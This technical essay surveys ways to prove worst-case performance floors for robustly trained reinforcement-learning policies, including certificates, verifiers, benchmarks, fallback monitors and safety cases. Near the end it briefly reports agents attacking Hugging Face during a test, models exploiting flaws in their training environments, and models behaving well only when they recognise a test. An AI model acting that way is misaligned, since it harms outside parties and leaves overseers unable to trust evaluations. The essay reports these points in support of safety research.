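*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a certificate that limits how far the current policy falls short of the best one, which a lower bound on return does not do. The certificate is a number U_t, computed from the data so far, and the limit holds with high probability. A practitioner can wait to deploy until U_t drops below some tolerance, but a small U_t does not guarantee a minimum return.

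An upper limit on the best achievable return, combined with a lower limit on the policy's return, also bounds the policy's loss. *Performance guarantees for model-based Approximate Dynamic Programming in continuous spaces* (Beuchat, Georghiou and Lygeros, 2016) studies methods that obtain limits on the best achievable performance from a Bellman inequality over a fixed basis. The methods minimise costs under a known model, so the inequality gives a lower limit on the best achievable cost. When rewards are maximised instead, any bounded function *U* with U ≥ TU at every state is an upper limit on the optimal value.

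An upper limit on the best achievable worst-case return is easier to establish than a floor under a given policy's worst-case return. The upper limit requires only one suitable model for each state and action, while the floor requires an inequality to hold for every model in the set. For example, the best return under the nominal model is always an upper limit. If that return is 60 and a policy has a floor of 45, the policy's worst-case return is at most 15 below the best achievable worst-case return.

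### Why the check is difficult

A single violation, even at a state absent from the data, can invalidate the lower bound on performance, because the opponent may be able to steer the system to that state. In the crash example, the fitted values fail the check immediately, but only if it includes the crash state.

Brute force can handle larger problems when checking a policy than when planning. For the ten-quantity problem with its 66 weights, the check takes one pass over the ten trillion states and needs no large table. If each processor core can check a million states per second, 100 cores need a little over a day. With fifteen quantities at twenty levels each, the same machines would take about 10,000 years. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so checking a finite number of them is enough only with an argument that covers the states in between.

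### Exact checks with polynomials

Suppose a controller keeps a cart near a mark. If the cart is at distance *x*, the reward is −*x*² and the next position is *ax* plus random noise with mean zero and variance 0.01. At every step, an opponent chooses the coefficient *a* from the range 0.8 to 0.9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, we can check the function *v*(*x*) = −5.05*x*² − 5.

The opponent does most harm with a = 0.9 at every position, because this gives the largest expected squared distance, 0.81x² + 0.01. The update is therefore

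−x² − 0.99 · [5.05(0.81x² + 0.01) + 5] ≈ −5.0496x² − 4.999995

Both coefficients are slightly closer to zero than those of *v*, so the update does not lower *v* anywhere. This single comparison proves a floor for infinitely many positions. (The rewards are unbounded, but Iyengar's argument still works because the discounted expected squared distance shrinks to zero over time.)

A computer can check whether a quadratic form in several variables is nonnegative everywhere by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix. Beuchat and colleagues list methods used to enforce Bellman inequalities at all states. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the S-procedure restricts the inequality to a region defined by quadratic constraints. For polynomial systems, the sum-of-squares method involves trying to write the difference between the inequality's two sides as a sum of squared polynomials, which can never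 be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 3 = (x − 1)² + 2 is positive for every *x*.

The sum-of-squares method needs more computation as the degree of the polynomials rises. With ten variables, a general polynomial of degree four requires a matrix with 66 rows, and one of degree eight requires 1,001 rows. The dynamics and the policy must also have a suitable algebraic form. A greedy policy usually switches abruptly between actions, so each region where it takes a single action needs its own check. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the method can fail to prove a lower bound that holds.

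A less strict condition is v ≤ T_π^M v, where T_π^M stands for M successive updates. A function may fail the test after one update but pass after several, and applying the longer update repeatedly still proves that v is a floor. Beuchat and colleagues use this idea for their bounds on the optimum. They bound the fitting error by 2/(1−γ^M) times the smallest sup-norm error the basis allows. At γ = 0.95, this factor falls from 40 for M = 1 to about 5 for M = 10. However, each extra update adds constraints, which makes the optimisation larger.

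They warn that such bounds may be too conservative for practical use, because the smallest sup-norm error can be very large. In a one-dimensional example, they find that a larger M can give a tighter bound on the optimum but a worse policy. For problems whose values vary widely across states, they weight the error by a Lyapunov function, a positive function whose discounted expected value always decreases. The same weighting works for floors. If ℓ is positive, γ times its largest expected next value is at most βℓ(s) with β < 1, and an update lowers *v* by at most εℓ(s) at each state, then v − εℓ/(1−β) is a floor. Errors can therefore be large far from the target without greatly lowering the floor near it.

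### Uncertain parameters that stay fixed

In many systems a single unknown number, such as the amount of friction, affects every state, and a rectangular set cannot represent this shared dependence. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add the unknown parameters to the state as extra variables that never change. A certificate is then a function of the original state and the parameters. For a fixed policy, checking the certificate over all states and parameter values covers every model in the set without letting the opponent use different models in different states.

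Mallik and Žikelić's certificates concern the probability of an event, such as reaching a target. One can prove that a system reaches a target by finding a nonnegative function whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system arrives. Before arrival, the function's value is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current value. Mallik and Žikelić search for such certificates in three steps.

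1. Choose polynomials with unknown coefficients for the certificate and, if necessary, the policy.
2. Write the certificate's conditions as inequalities that must hold for all relevant states and parameter values.
3. Remove the "for all" requirement with algebraic results on positive polynomials, and use a constraint solver to find the coefficients.

When the solver finds no proof for a range of parameter values, the program splits the range in half and tries again. In the experiments, a random walk starts between 2 and 3 on a line and has to reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. The problems have one state variable and at most two unknown parameters, and the polynomials have 9 or 11 unknown coefficients. With both parameters unknown, the faster of the two solvers classified at least 87.5% of the parameter range in about 177 seconds. The other exceeded the 900-second limit before classifying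 70%. Mallik and Žikelić acknowledge that the method currently scales poorly.

Their policies can also depend on the parameters, so a proof may show only that a suitable policy exists for each value of the friction, not that one policy works for all values without taking the friction as an input. To certify a finished policy, one would fix its actions and search only for the certificate.

### Value functions as certificates

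In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) aim to replace this search with ordinary policy evaluation. They give a reward of 1 in states that satisfy a goal and 0 elsewhere. If the policy reaches the goal with probability one, the expected value of the next state is higher than the current value until the policy reaches the goal. Subtracting the value function from its maximum, 1/(1−γ), therefore gives a supermartingale certificate. They extend this to tasks with several conditions, such as visiting one place repeatedly while avoiding another, and the theory covers continuous states.

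The experiments solve the value equations directly on a finite grid world and then check the certificate's conditions. A fitted value function would have to be very accurate to pass the same check. If the policy takes up to 500 steps on average to reach the goal, the guaranteed increase per step is (1−γ)γ^499, or about 0.00007 at γ = 0.99. The values range from 0 to 100, but a fitting error half the size of that increase could cancel it. The method shows what function to look for, but a fixed basis may not be able to approximate it closely enough.

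### Finite models and verified checkers

For a finite model, software can check the inequality one state at a time. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, do this for the probability of reaching a target and for total rewards. Model-checking software can itself contain programming errors, unsound algorithms and rounding errors, so their program returns a certificate with its answer, which a smaller program checks. They proved the theory correct in the proof assistant Isabelle and generated the checker from the formalized theory.

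These certificates can also cover an uncertainty set. Once the policy is fixed, only the opponent has choices left, so if it has finitely many options in each state, the worst case is an ordinary MDP in which the opponent picks actions to minimise the result. With a discount factor below 1, the Bellman inequality is enough. Without discounting, a system that loops forever can satisfy the inequality and appear to reach its target, so Chatterjee and colleagues add a ranking function, which limits the distance to the target and rules out such false proofs. They used the method to certify the reference results of a standard collection of benchmark models.

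A designer can apply finite methods to a continuous system by dividing its state space into cells. For each cell, the designer computes the lowest possible reward and the range of probabilities of moving to every other cell. The result is a finite robust MDP in which the opponent also chooses the system's position within the cell, as in RAAM. If the ranges are correct, the finite model's worst-case value is a lower bound on the original system's value.

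The difficulty is again the number of cells. Suppose ten quantities each range from 0 to 1, and the amount by which an update lowers *v* changes by no more than the largest change in any one quantity. Keeping the error between checked points within 0.01 then requires fifty cells per quantity, or about 10¹⁷ cells in total. A coarser grid takes less computation but gives a more pessimistic bound.

### Sampled constraints

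A common alternative is to check the inequality at randomly chosen states. If a fixed function passes at a million independent samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence that violations make up at most about three millionths of the sampling distribution. If that distribution covers ten trillion states evenly, up to 30 million of them may still violate the inequality. If the sampled states were also used to choose the weights, the test needs more of them to support the same conclusion.

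*From Global to Local* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee for a learned policy. It bounds how far nearby trajectories can move apart and uses this bound to compute a lower bound on the value function around tested starting points. With a stated confidence, the probability of wrongly classifying an unsafe state as safe is then below a chosen level under the distribution that generated the samples. The guarantee can therefore fail in deployment if the system visits the misclassified states more often than they occur in that distribution.

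When next states are sampled, the opponent's update must also be accurate at each tested state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) handles this in a finite problem by drawing the same number of next states for every state and action. It builds Kullback–Leibler uncertainty sets around the observed frequencies and uses the worst case over those sets to decide whether a policy meets its safety constraints. Among the policies that pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return, without using the uncertainty sets to rank them.

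### Verifying neural networks

If the policy or the value function is a neural network, a verifier can compute a guaranteed range for its outputs over a box of inputs by carrying upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. If these limits keep the shortfall below ε throughout the box, the box passes. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and checks each part.

Simple interval calculations often give limits that are too wide because they treat related quantities as independent. For a number *x* between 0 and 1, they place x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always zero. This matters for a Bellman inequality, which compares two nearly equal quantities. If v(s) and its update both vary between 49 and 51 over a box of states, separate limits allow a shortfall of 2 even when the true one never exceeds 0.01. Verifiers that track the relation between the two give tighter limits,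 but large networks with many inputs still need many boxes.

Randomised smoothing checks a policy without looking inside the network. It adds Gaussian noise to the policy's observations, so the expected return changes only gradually when an attacker alters them. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) calculates a perturbation radius within which the expected return stays above a chosen threshold. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) estimates a lower bound on a utility that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It uses a small set of simulated runs to tune the bound and a larger set to estimate it with a margin for sampling error.

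These certificates apply to trained neural policies, but they cover errors in what the policy observes, not changes in how the system responds to its actions. A robot that tolerates a noisy position sensor may still fall on a wet floor.

### Improving on an existing policy

Often a company already has a policy in use and wants to know whether a new one would be worse. In *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015) assume an estimated model and a known limit e(s, a) on its error. They measure this error as the sum of absolute differences between the true and estimated transition probabilities. They call a policy safe if its true return is at least that of the existing policy, the baseline.

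Of their methods, the one that needs the least computation solves the estimated model after subtracting γe(s, a)/(1−γ) from each reward, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and e(s, a) bounds the error in the estimated transition probabilities. Each policy's return in this adjusted model is a lower bound on its true return. The method returns the policy with the highest bound if that bound exceeds the baseline's known return, and otherwise keeps the baseline. The deduction is large at long horizons. At γ = 0.99, an error bound of 0.02 subtracts 1.98 from a reward that can only vary by 2.

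Solving a robust MDP over the same error set takes more computation but gives a higher bound, so the accept-or-reject test accepts more policies. The test also works with a fitted value function if its floor has passed a check at every state. Another of their methods maximizes the return in the simulator subject to a worst-case safety constraint, but the resulting policy depends on the state of a simulated system that has to run alongside the real one.

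A test that bounds the new policy's return and the baseline's return separately can still reject a new policy that is better under every model. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which the new policy earns one more point than the baseline and then faces the same uncertainty.

| Model | Baseline return | New policy's return | Difference |
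|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | −10 | −9 | 1 |

The new policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is 10, so a test that compares these two numbers keeps the baseline. Petrik and colleagues instead compare both policies under the same model. With ρ(π, P) for the return of policy π under model P, and π_B for the baseline, they solve

max over π of min over P of [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) ]

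The baseline scores zero, so the solution never scores below zero. If the true model is in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline. Petrik and colleagues also bound the new policy's loss relative to the optimum, with a factor of 2γ/(1−γ)² multiplying the average model errors along the paths of the optimal and baseline policies. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 19,800, so this part of the bound is informative only if the model is extremely accurate. The new policy's loss is also never greater than the baseline's, which is the more useful guarantee when the model is poor.

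The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the baseline has an expected return of 2 under one model and 1 under another. One alternative has expected returns of 3 and 1, and another has 2 and 2. Each improves on the baseline under only one model, but choosing between them with equal probability raises the expected return by ½ under both.

Sharing a model between the two policies makes the problem much harder. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard. A change to the model that harms the new policy may harm the baseline more, so the worst model depends on effects across many states and cannot be found by solving each state separately. This difficulty disappears if the transitions under the baseline are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP.

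Their practical algorithm assumes this special case by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. They argue that the data often come from running the baseline, and that errors in its transitions affect both policies similarly. But this assumption can remove the safety guarantee. Suppose the baseline ends the process immediately for a reward of 1, so it never visits a certain state. The action it would take there earns 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, but all three recorded attempts earned 2. The algorithm treats the estimated reward of 2 as exact and switches to a route through that state, where the expected reward is only 0.8.

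### The baseline experiments

The first test in the 2016 paper is a small grid that models how customers interact with a website. The columns are stages of the interaction, and the rows are qualities such as satisfaction. The baseline is the best policy that ignores the rows. Averaged over 40 runs, the practical algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, while planning on the estimated model alone could do much worse than it. The data came from random actions, so the argument that the baseline's own transitions are well known did not apply.

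The second test is an energy-trading problem with a battery. The designer knows how the battery charges and discharges, so only the movement between ten price levels is uncertain, which greatly reduces the data needed. By the paper's error formula, a problem with 100 states and 1,000 state-action pairs needs about 15,800 observations per pair, or nearly 16 million in total, to reach an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The ten price levels need about 24,500 in total.

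The baseline used only three price levels. Petrik and colleagues report that their algorithm had the best average over five runs in most cases. It kept the baseline's actions at rarely observed prices and changed them where it had more data. Both problems were small enough to store the values in a table, so neither experiment shows how the method would behave with a fitted value function.

### What test runs establish

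Running the finished policy in a simulator directly estimates its return under that simulator's model. If each run's total reward lies between −100 and 100, about 60,000 independent runs are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true average is no more than 1 below the observed one. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. At γ = 0.99, stopping each run after 688 steps changes the total by at most 0.1.

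This result does not depend on the number of states or the quality of the basis, but it applies only to the tested model and the starting states used in the runs. Testing 100 models requires about 150,000 runs per model for all the conclusions to hold together with 95% confidence, and the models in between remain untested. With ten uncertain parameters, combining only their lowest and highest values already gives 1,024 models, and the worst model may have values between those extremes.

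With additional assumptions, the tests can also bound the failure probability under other models. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of every permitted model from the simulator is at most 0.01 per step. The divergence over a whole episode is then at most 1. If 3,000 runs all succeed, the failure probability in the simulator is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, which limits the failure probability under any permitted model to about 22%. If the divergence is at most 0.001 per step, the limit is about 3.7%. This bound requires neither a fitted value function nor a visit to every state, but it weakens quickly as episodes get longer.

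Without such an assumption, tests can only lower the estimate of the worst case. Each tested model gives an upper limit on the policy's worst-case return, up to sampling error, because the worst model in the set is at least as bad. If the lowest tested average is 30 and a certificate gives a floor of 25, the worst-case return from those starting states is between about 25 and 30. Without a certificate, it could be anywhere from −100 to about 30.

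## What the missing bound means for deployment

A policy trained with a robust method over a fixed basis may be perfectly safe. The missing bound means only that the training method does not prove it, so anyone who wants to deploy the policy has to argue for its safety in another way. Such an argument needs four claims:

1. The uncertainty set contains the real environment.
2. The reward counts every serious harm as a loss.
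3. The fitted values do not overstate the policy's worst-case return.
4. Someone has checked the finished policy in the conditions where it will operate.

Exact robust planning with a table would establish the third claim and leave the other three open.

### Whether the set contains the real system

The best evidence for an uncertainty set comes from checking whether its models can account for recorded transitions that the designer held back when building it. But a rectangular set places a separate constraint on every state-action pair, and all of these constraints have to hold at once. With 1,000 pairs and a 95% confidence interval for each, about 50 intervals will miss the true probability. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 hold, the designer has to make each interval about twice as wide.

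Recorded data also describe the system as it was at the time, but tyres wear, floors get wet and suppliers change parts. The set of models varies only what the designer thought to vary. For example, a set built by changing masses, friction and motor strength contains no model in which commands reach the motors late. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the strongest robust methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that delays alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, since a hopping robot falls over when a correction comes late.

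One response is to start with a wide set and let data shrink it. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) applies this approach to an aircraft that moves between locations, each holding one of a finite list of threat types. The type determines what the aircraft is likely to observe there and how likely the threat is to detect the aircraft. The planner begins with every type on the list, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and drops those that become implausible. Choi and Li prove a lower bound on expected performance that holds as long as the planner has not dropped the true types.

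If the true type is not on the planner's list, more data can make the planner less safe. Suppose the list has two types, which detect the aircraft in 1% and 10% of sensing actions, and the real threat detects it in 3%. After 200 sensing actions and six detections, the data are about 107 times as likely under the 1% type as under the 10% type. A planner that started with equal probabilities would then give the 1% type a probability of about 99% and may drop the 10% type. If it does, it will plan for a third of the true risk, even though its plans were cautious enough before it had any data.

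### Harms outside the reward, and conditions outside the tests

Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. One policy, trained with randomly varied physics, succeeded in 99.6% of episodes even though the test conditions lay outside its training range. It exceeded its budget for joint strain in every one of those episodes. The task reward did not include joint strain, so a proof that the arm opens the drawer under every model in the set would not have covered it.

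To support the second claim, a designer can list the harms and record each one separately from the reward. The designer can also include a separate cost in training. SPiDR, one of the methods in the comparison, adds a penalty to the cost where differently randomised simulators disagree about the next state. It opened the drawer just as reliably and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. People who know the task still have to supply the list of harms, and an omission may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

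The theory of the training method rarely helps establish the third claim at long horizons, where the loss bound can reach 200, the full width of the scale from −100 to 100. A certificate checked at every state establishes the claim, while test runs can only refute it.

The fourth claim fails when something changes between the check and the use. The developer may retrain the policy, or the customer may fit a different camera. Small changes can matter more than large ones. Chen and colleagues trained a robot to insert a battery into a computer mouse, using a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest tested change in gravity but only 33% under image blur. The blur changed 13% of the image. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced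 performance, so passing the brightness test didn't show that the model could handle blur.

### What a floor on expected return permits

Even if all four claims hold and the floor is exact, it is a floor on an average. Let M be the highest possible return of a run, *d* the highest return of a run that includes a disaster, and L the floor on expected return. The probability *p* of a disaster then satisfies L ≤ pd + (1−p)M, which gives

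p ≤ (M − L)/(M − d)

With M = 100, d = −100 and L = 90, the disaster can still happen in up to 5% of runs. To lower that limit to one in a million, the floor L would have to be within 0.0002 of the maximum M.

Discounting weakens the limit further. Consider a controller that earns 1 per step, always crashes at step 500, and earns −1 at every step afterwards. At γ = 0.99, its return is about 98.7 out of a possible 100. A proved lower bound of 98 on the return is therefore compatible with a crash in every run.

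A larger penalty for crashing helps, but it also widens the range of values, and fitting errors usually grow with that range. The alternative is to bound the probability of disaster directly. If a disaster earns 1, everything else earns 0 and there is no discounting, the value of a policy is its probability of disaster. The opponent tries to maximise this probability, and the certificates for events described earlier work with it. The acceptable probability depends on how often people use the system. A fleet that runs 10,000 missions a day will average about one disaster a day if the probability per mission is one in 10,000.

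### When a valid set is too wide

An uncertainty set wide enough to contain the truth can also make the best robust policy useless. A delivery robot can cross a ramp or stay in its dock. Crossing earns 10 if the robot stays upright and −90 if it falls, and staying earns 0. With a fall probability of *p*, crossing is worth

10(1−p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

At a typical site the robot falls 2% of the time, so crossing is worth 8.

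| Highest fall probability in the set | Worst-case value of crossing | Robust choice | Value of that choice at a typical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | cross | 8 |
| 9% | 1 | cross | 8 |
| 12% | −2 | stay | 0 |
| 30% | −20 | stay | 0 |

If one site in a hundred has a fall probability of 12%, an uncertainty set that covers every site must include 12%, and the robot then stays in its dock at every site. Its lower bound of 0 is correct, but it makes no deliveries. Crossing at every site would earn 7.9 on average.

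The robot could test the ramp first. Suppose a test lowers the reward by 1 and reveals whether the ramp is slippery. Testing and then choosing earns 7 at a typical site and −1 at a slippery one, where the robot stays put. The worst case of −1 is less than the 0 from staying without a test, so a robust planner doesn't test and never collects the data that would allow a smaller set. Choi and Li address this by adding a reward for visiting locations that the aircraft has neglected. Without such a reward, the designer has to collect the data before deployment, preferably at each site, so that one bad ramp does not determine the policy for all of them.

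### How robustly trained policies perform in tests

The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* covers 14 robust methods and six standard ones. The tasks were to control walking robots, robot hands and arms, a ball in a maze, a racing car and a lunar lander. Chen and colleagues trained each policy under normal conditions or by the method's own procedure, then froze it and tested it under 220 changes to the environment. They used five training runs per method and 20 test episodes per condition, and rescaled the scores so that fixed reference returns for each task correspond to 0 and 100.

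The robust methods did better on average at every level of change, but their lead fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the largest. In the walking-robot tests, gravity, body shape or motor strength changed by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the largest. Domain randomisation, one of the robust methods, trains on these robots with changes of up to 10%, so the mildest tests are at the edge of its training range. That probably explains part of why the lead shrank.

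The lead does not isolate the effect of robust training, because the methods differ in other ways. Among the robust variants that learn by interaction, the best one trained for about five million steps, while the ordinary algorithm it builds on trained for two million. The comparison also includes RFQI, the robust fitted Q-iteration method of Panaganti and colleagues, but no ordinary counterpart, so the results do not show how much RFQI's worst-case update contributes. All the policies use neural networks, so the scores are evidence about robust training in general more than about linear fits.

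A method's intended purpose also poorly predicted its strengths. The variant that did best against disturbed actions was trained against false observations. When Chen and colleagues combined several changes, the strongest method that learns by interaction and the strongest that learns from recorded data both fell below half their normal scores. On a simulated humanoid robot, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

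Studies of a single new method tend to report larger gains. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, trained a simulated drone to carry a load of up to 0.25 kg on a cable up to 0.5 m long. They tested it with a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random disturbances up to twice as strong as in training.

| Training method | Crashes in the harder test | Tracking error without a crash |
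|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 18.2 cm |
| Learned opponent that applies forces | 25% | 15.2 cm |
| Focus on the worst outcomes | 16% | 13.9 cm |
| Randomised physics | 12% | 14.6 cm |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 0% | 9.4 cm |

The ranking is encouraging, but the crash rates are uncertain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes for the crash figures, yet 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If the new method did fly 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A policy that crashes 12% of the time would complete 20 episodes without a crash about 8% of the time.

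Their method also illustrates how a sound formula can depend on an unreliable value function. For a Kullback–Leibler set of radius ε, the worst-case expected value of the next state is

max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) log E[e^(−ηV(s′))] − ε/η }

with the expectation under the nominal model. Kim and Sreenath train a network to predict the best η, and a second mechanism gives more weight to simulators in which the policy does badly. They argue that the formula covers the whole uncertainty set, whereas an opponent that tries out a finite list of models can miss the worst one. That is correct for a given V. But the formula adds no caution if the fitted V gives a crash and a safe landing the same value, as in the earlier crash example.

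### Average scores and searched worst cases

A policy that scores 90 in nine settings and 0 in the tenth has an average of 81. A policy that scores 80 in all ten has a slightly lower average but a far better worst case. Most of the figures above are averages, so they don't show whether a policy fails badly in one setting.

Testing at fixed settings does not locate the worst case either. Kim and Sreenath also trained a two-legged walking robot and varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time, from half to one and a half times the normal value in steps of a tenth. That gives 41 settings, while testing every combination of those values would take 14,641. The results did not worsen steadily towards the extremes, as the policy did better with half the normal inertia than with 0.6 times.

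A search for the worst case runs the policy in one setting, moves to another where the return is likely to be lower, and repeats. The lowest return it finds is still only an upper limit on the worst-case return. Some benchmarks include a partial version of this search. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the task description, current state and reward, and let it choose false observations for a simulated four-legged robot. More frequent attacks did more harm. The false observations harmed an ordinarily trained policy more than uniform random noise from the same range did, so testing with random noise alone would have made the policy look safer than it was.

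*RobustRLlib* also includes attacks, but its attack on observations searches for the small change that most alters the policy's action, and the new action may not be worse. Neither benchmark searches all the permitted changes for the lowest return, so neither gives even a good estimate of the worst-case values that robust theory is about.

### Monitoring and a fallback controller

Many engineers would deploy a policy based on good test results if it is monitored and a simpler controller can take over. The best argument for this is that even a proven bound depends on an uncertainty set that someone chose using data and judgement. The monitor and backup controller can also deal with failures that nobody modelled.

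If the policy fails in one mission in 1,000, the monitor detects 99% of those failures in time, and the fallback handles 99% of the detected failures, then about one mission in 50,000 ends badly. The fallback can often be as simple as braking. A designer can then prove that braking is safe from every state in some region, under every model in the set, and have the monitor take over before the robot can leave that region. This guarantee does not depend on the trained policy or its fitted values, so the missing bound affects how well the robot does its job but not its safety.

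OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly argues for layering several kinds of protection around language-model agents, so that the failure of one need not lead to harm. In July 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI had learned that isolating them was not enough on its own.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If a tenth of the policy's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both use the same camera, the rate rises to about one in 8,500. Some machines also lack a simple safe action. A warehouse robot can stop, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall too.

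### The argument for quantitative proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a three-part approach to quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a probabilistic bound, and it can cover a set or a distribution of world models.

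A robust MDP with a certificate fits this description well. The uncertainty set is a set of world models, the specification is a required performance floor or a limit on the probability of harm, and the verifier is the program that checks the certificate. Robust training over a fixed basis supplies at most the world models and the specification, so its output fits the description only after it passes a verifier's check.

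The argument for proof is hard to rebut when the concern is rare catastrophes. To show by testing that a disaster occurs in fewer than one mission in a million, a developer needs about three million missions without one, and strictly speaking the count starts again after each retraining. Layering safeguards such as a monitor and a fallback does not avoid this problem. About 300 successful trials are enough to support 99% reliability for each safeguard separately, but their combined reliability depends on how often they fail together, and measuring such a rare event takes about as many trials as testing the whole system. A proof covers combinations of circumstances that no one thought to test, provided the world model includes them.

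That condition is also the main weakness of the proposal. A proof that assumes a robot's commands always arrive on time does not apply when they arrive late. Recent work has not removed the difficulty. Choi and Li's guarantee depends on the true threat being on their list. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) expresses doubt that arguments about AI models can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

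For most controllers, then, it makes sense to prove that the fallback and the rule for switching to it are safe, since both are small enough to check, and to rely on tests for the trained policy. Where no simple fallback exists and a failure could kill people, good average scores are not enough to justify deployment. In that case, a system too large to verify may have to be delayed or given a more limited job.

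### Safety cases and legal duties

A safety case sets out such an argument so that others can examine it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and recommends safety cases as one way to do this.

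For a robot controller, the four claims at the start of this section could form the main branches of the case, each with its own evidence. Using a robust training method would be only weak evidence for the third claim, even with a proof that the fit converges.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, once that part of the Act applies, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, but it does not require a proved worst-case bound. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in themselves or their surroundings, and developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. A developer could try to meet the article's requirements with tests, monitoring and a fallback. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers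 models under those rules and under California's law on frontier AI.

In its September text, OpenAI asks developers for structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers should review the case and each should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover training, not deployment. OpenAI's November text goes further, describing a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release to customers.

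The results on linear value fitting do not transfer directly to language-model agents. The theory assumes fixed features, a stated uncertainty set and a value function fitted by repeated robust updates. A language model's internal features change during training, developers usually train it directly to produce outputs that score well, and nobody has written down a set of transition models for the open internet. Such an agent has no projected robust operator, so neither the divergence examples nor the bounds apply to it. The claims about reward and operating conditions do carry over, but the problems they describe are harder to handle. OpenAI's guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their training environments, and tracking whether a model recognises that it is in a test. A language model, unlike a pendulum controller, might behave well only because it recognises a test,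 and its test results would then be poor evidence of how it behaves in use.
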